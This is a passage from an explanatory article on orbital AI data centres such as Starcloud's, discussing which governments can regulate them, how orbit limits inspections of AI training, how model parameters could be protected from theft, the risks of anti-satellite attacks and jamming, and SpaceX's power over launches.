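This would be difficult for a company like Starcloud. Its owners, engineers and factory are in the United States, and it launches on American rockets. A court could fine the company or order its managers to switch off a satellite, wherever the satellite was registered. The US would also remain a launching state for anything launched from its territory, so it would have a reason to keep control. Many AI rules also depend on where a company sells its product. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers providers that put models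 on the European market, even if the models run elsewhere.

A government could also easily cut off Starcloud's satellites by ordering the owner of the relay network to stop carrying their data. Starcloud might still be able to control them through its backup radio, but it could not serve many customers that way.

Regulators would mainly lose physical access. Inspectors can enter a building, count the chips and seize them, but in orbit they would have to rely on the operator's records and on what they could measure from a distance. Any future agreement that limited AI training and relied on inspections would need another way to check satellites, such as inspecting them before launch. The loss of access matters little while satellites are too poorly connected to train large models, but would matter more if companies built tight formations or structures like Starcloud-4.

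Authorities can still enforce the law against people on the ground, unless a government wants to protect the operator. A country with its own rockets, ground stations and chips could run whatever it liked in orbit, but it could do the same in a data centre on its own territory, which would be cheaper and harder to observe. Orbit therefore adds little to the danger that a determined government will ignore other countries' rules.

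### Protecting models from theft and attack

Satellites have a security advantage because nobody can walk up to a server in orbit or plug in a storage drive. The parameters of a leading AI model are very valuable, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, lists dishonest employees and physical access among the hardest threats to guard against. Forethought notes that no data centre yet meets RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments.

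But thieves could still attack from the ground. An intruder who took over the control centre could send commands to a satellite, and someone in the factory could tamper with the hardware before launch. In 2022 hackers broke into the ground systems of the satellite company Viasat and disabled thousands of modems across Europe. Forethought suggests launching satellites without a model, then sending up the encrypted parameters and never allowing the satellites to transmit them back. It would be worth enforcing that ban in the hardware, because Starcloud's laser links could carry even a very large model to the ground within minutes.

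Renting out room for other companies' chips complicates security. The customer would need encryption that neither Starcloud nor SpaceX could break, and all three would have to agree on who could update which software.

Satellites are much easier to attack than to steal from. Anyone can track them, and their large panels and radiators are fragile. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while a satellite costs a few million, so shooting down a constellation one satellite at a time would be a poor use of money. An attacker who did not care about its own satellites could instead scatter debris and damage many at once. Starcloud's satellites would be especially exposed because they would share a narrow range of orbits. Working for military customers would also give an enemy more reason to attack them.

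Jamming satellites is cheaper than destroying them and leaves no debris. According to Forethought, Iranian jamming in 2026 caused Starlink users to lose more than 80% of their data at times, and SpaceX reduced the losses to about 10% in some areas. Laser links between satellites are hard to jam, but the relay networks' radio links to the ground are not. Orbital data centres therefore suit secret models better than services that have to keep working during a war, unless the customer has a backup on the ground.

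### One company's control over launches

Forethought also worries about concentrated power, because SpaceX controls Starship and develops AI models. If orbit became the best place to add computing, SpaceX could decide how quickly its AI competitors could grow. It could also use its time as the only cheap launch provider to build a lead that would last after other large rockets arrived.

This danger grows with the share of computing that moves to orbit. While nearly all computing stays on the ground, an AI developer that could not get a launch would build there instead. The danger would become serious if power shortages or local opposition made it hard to expand on the ground just as Starship became cheap. SpaceX would still depend on others for many of its chips and on the government for its licences. A worried government could make fair access to launches a condition of those licences, which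 would be easier before SpaceX became dominant.

An independent Starcloud would give customers another supplier but do little to weaken SpaceX's control. Starcloud relies on SpaceX for launches and data links, and it plans to use SpaceX's tracking system, Stargaze, as one source of collision warnings.
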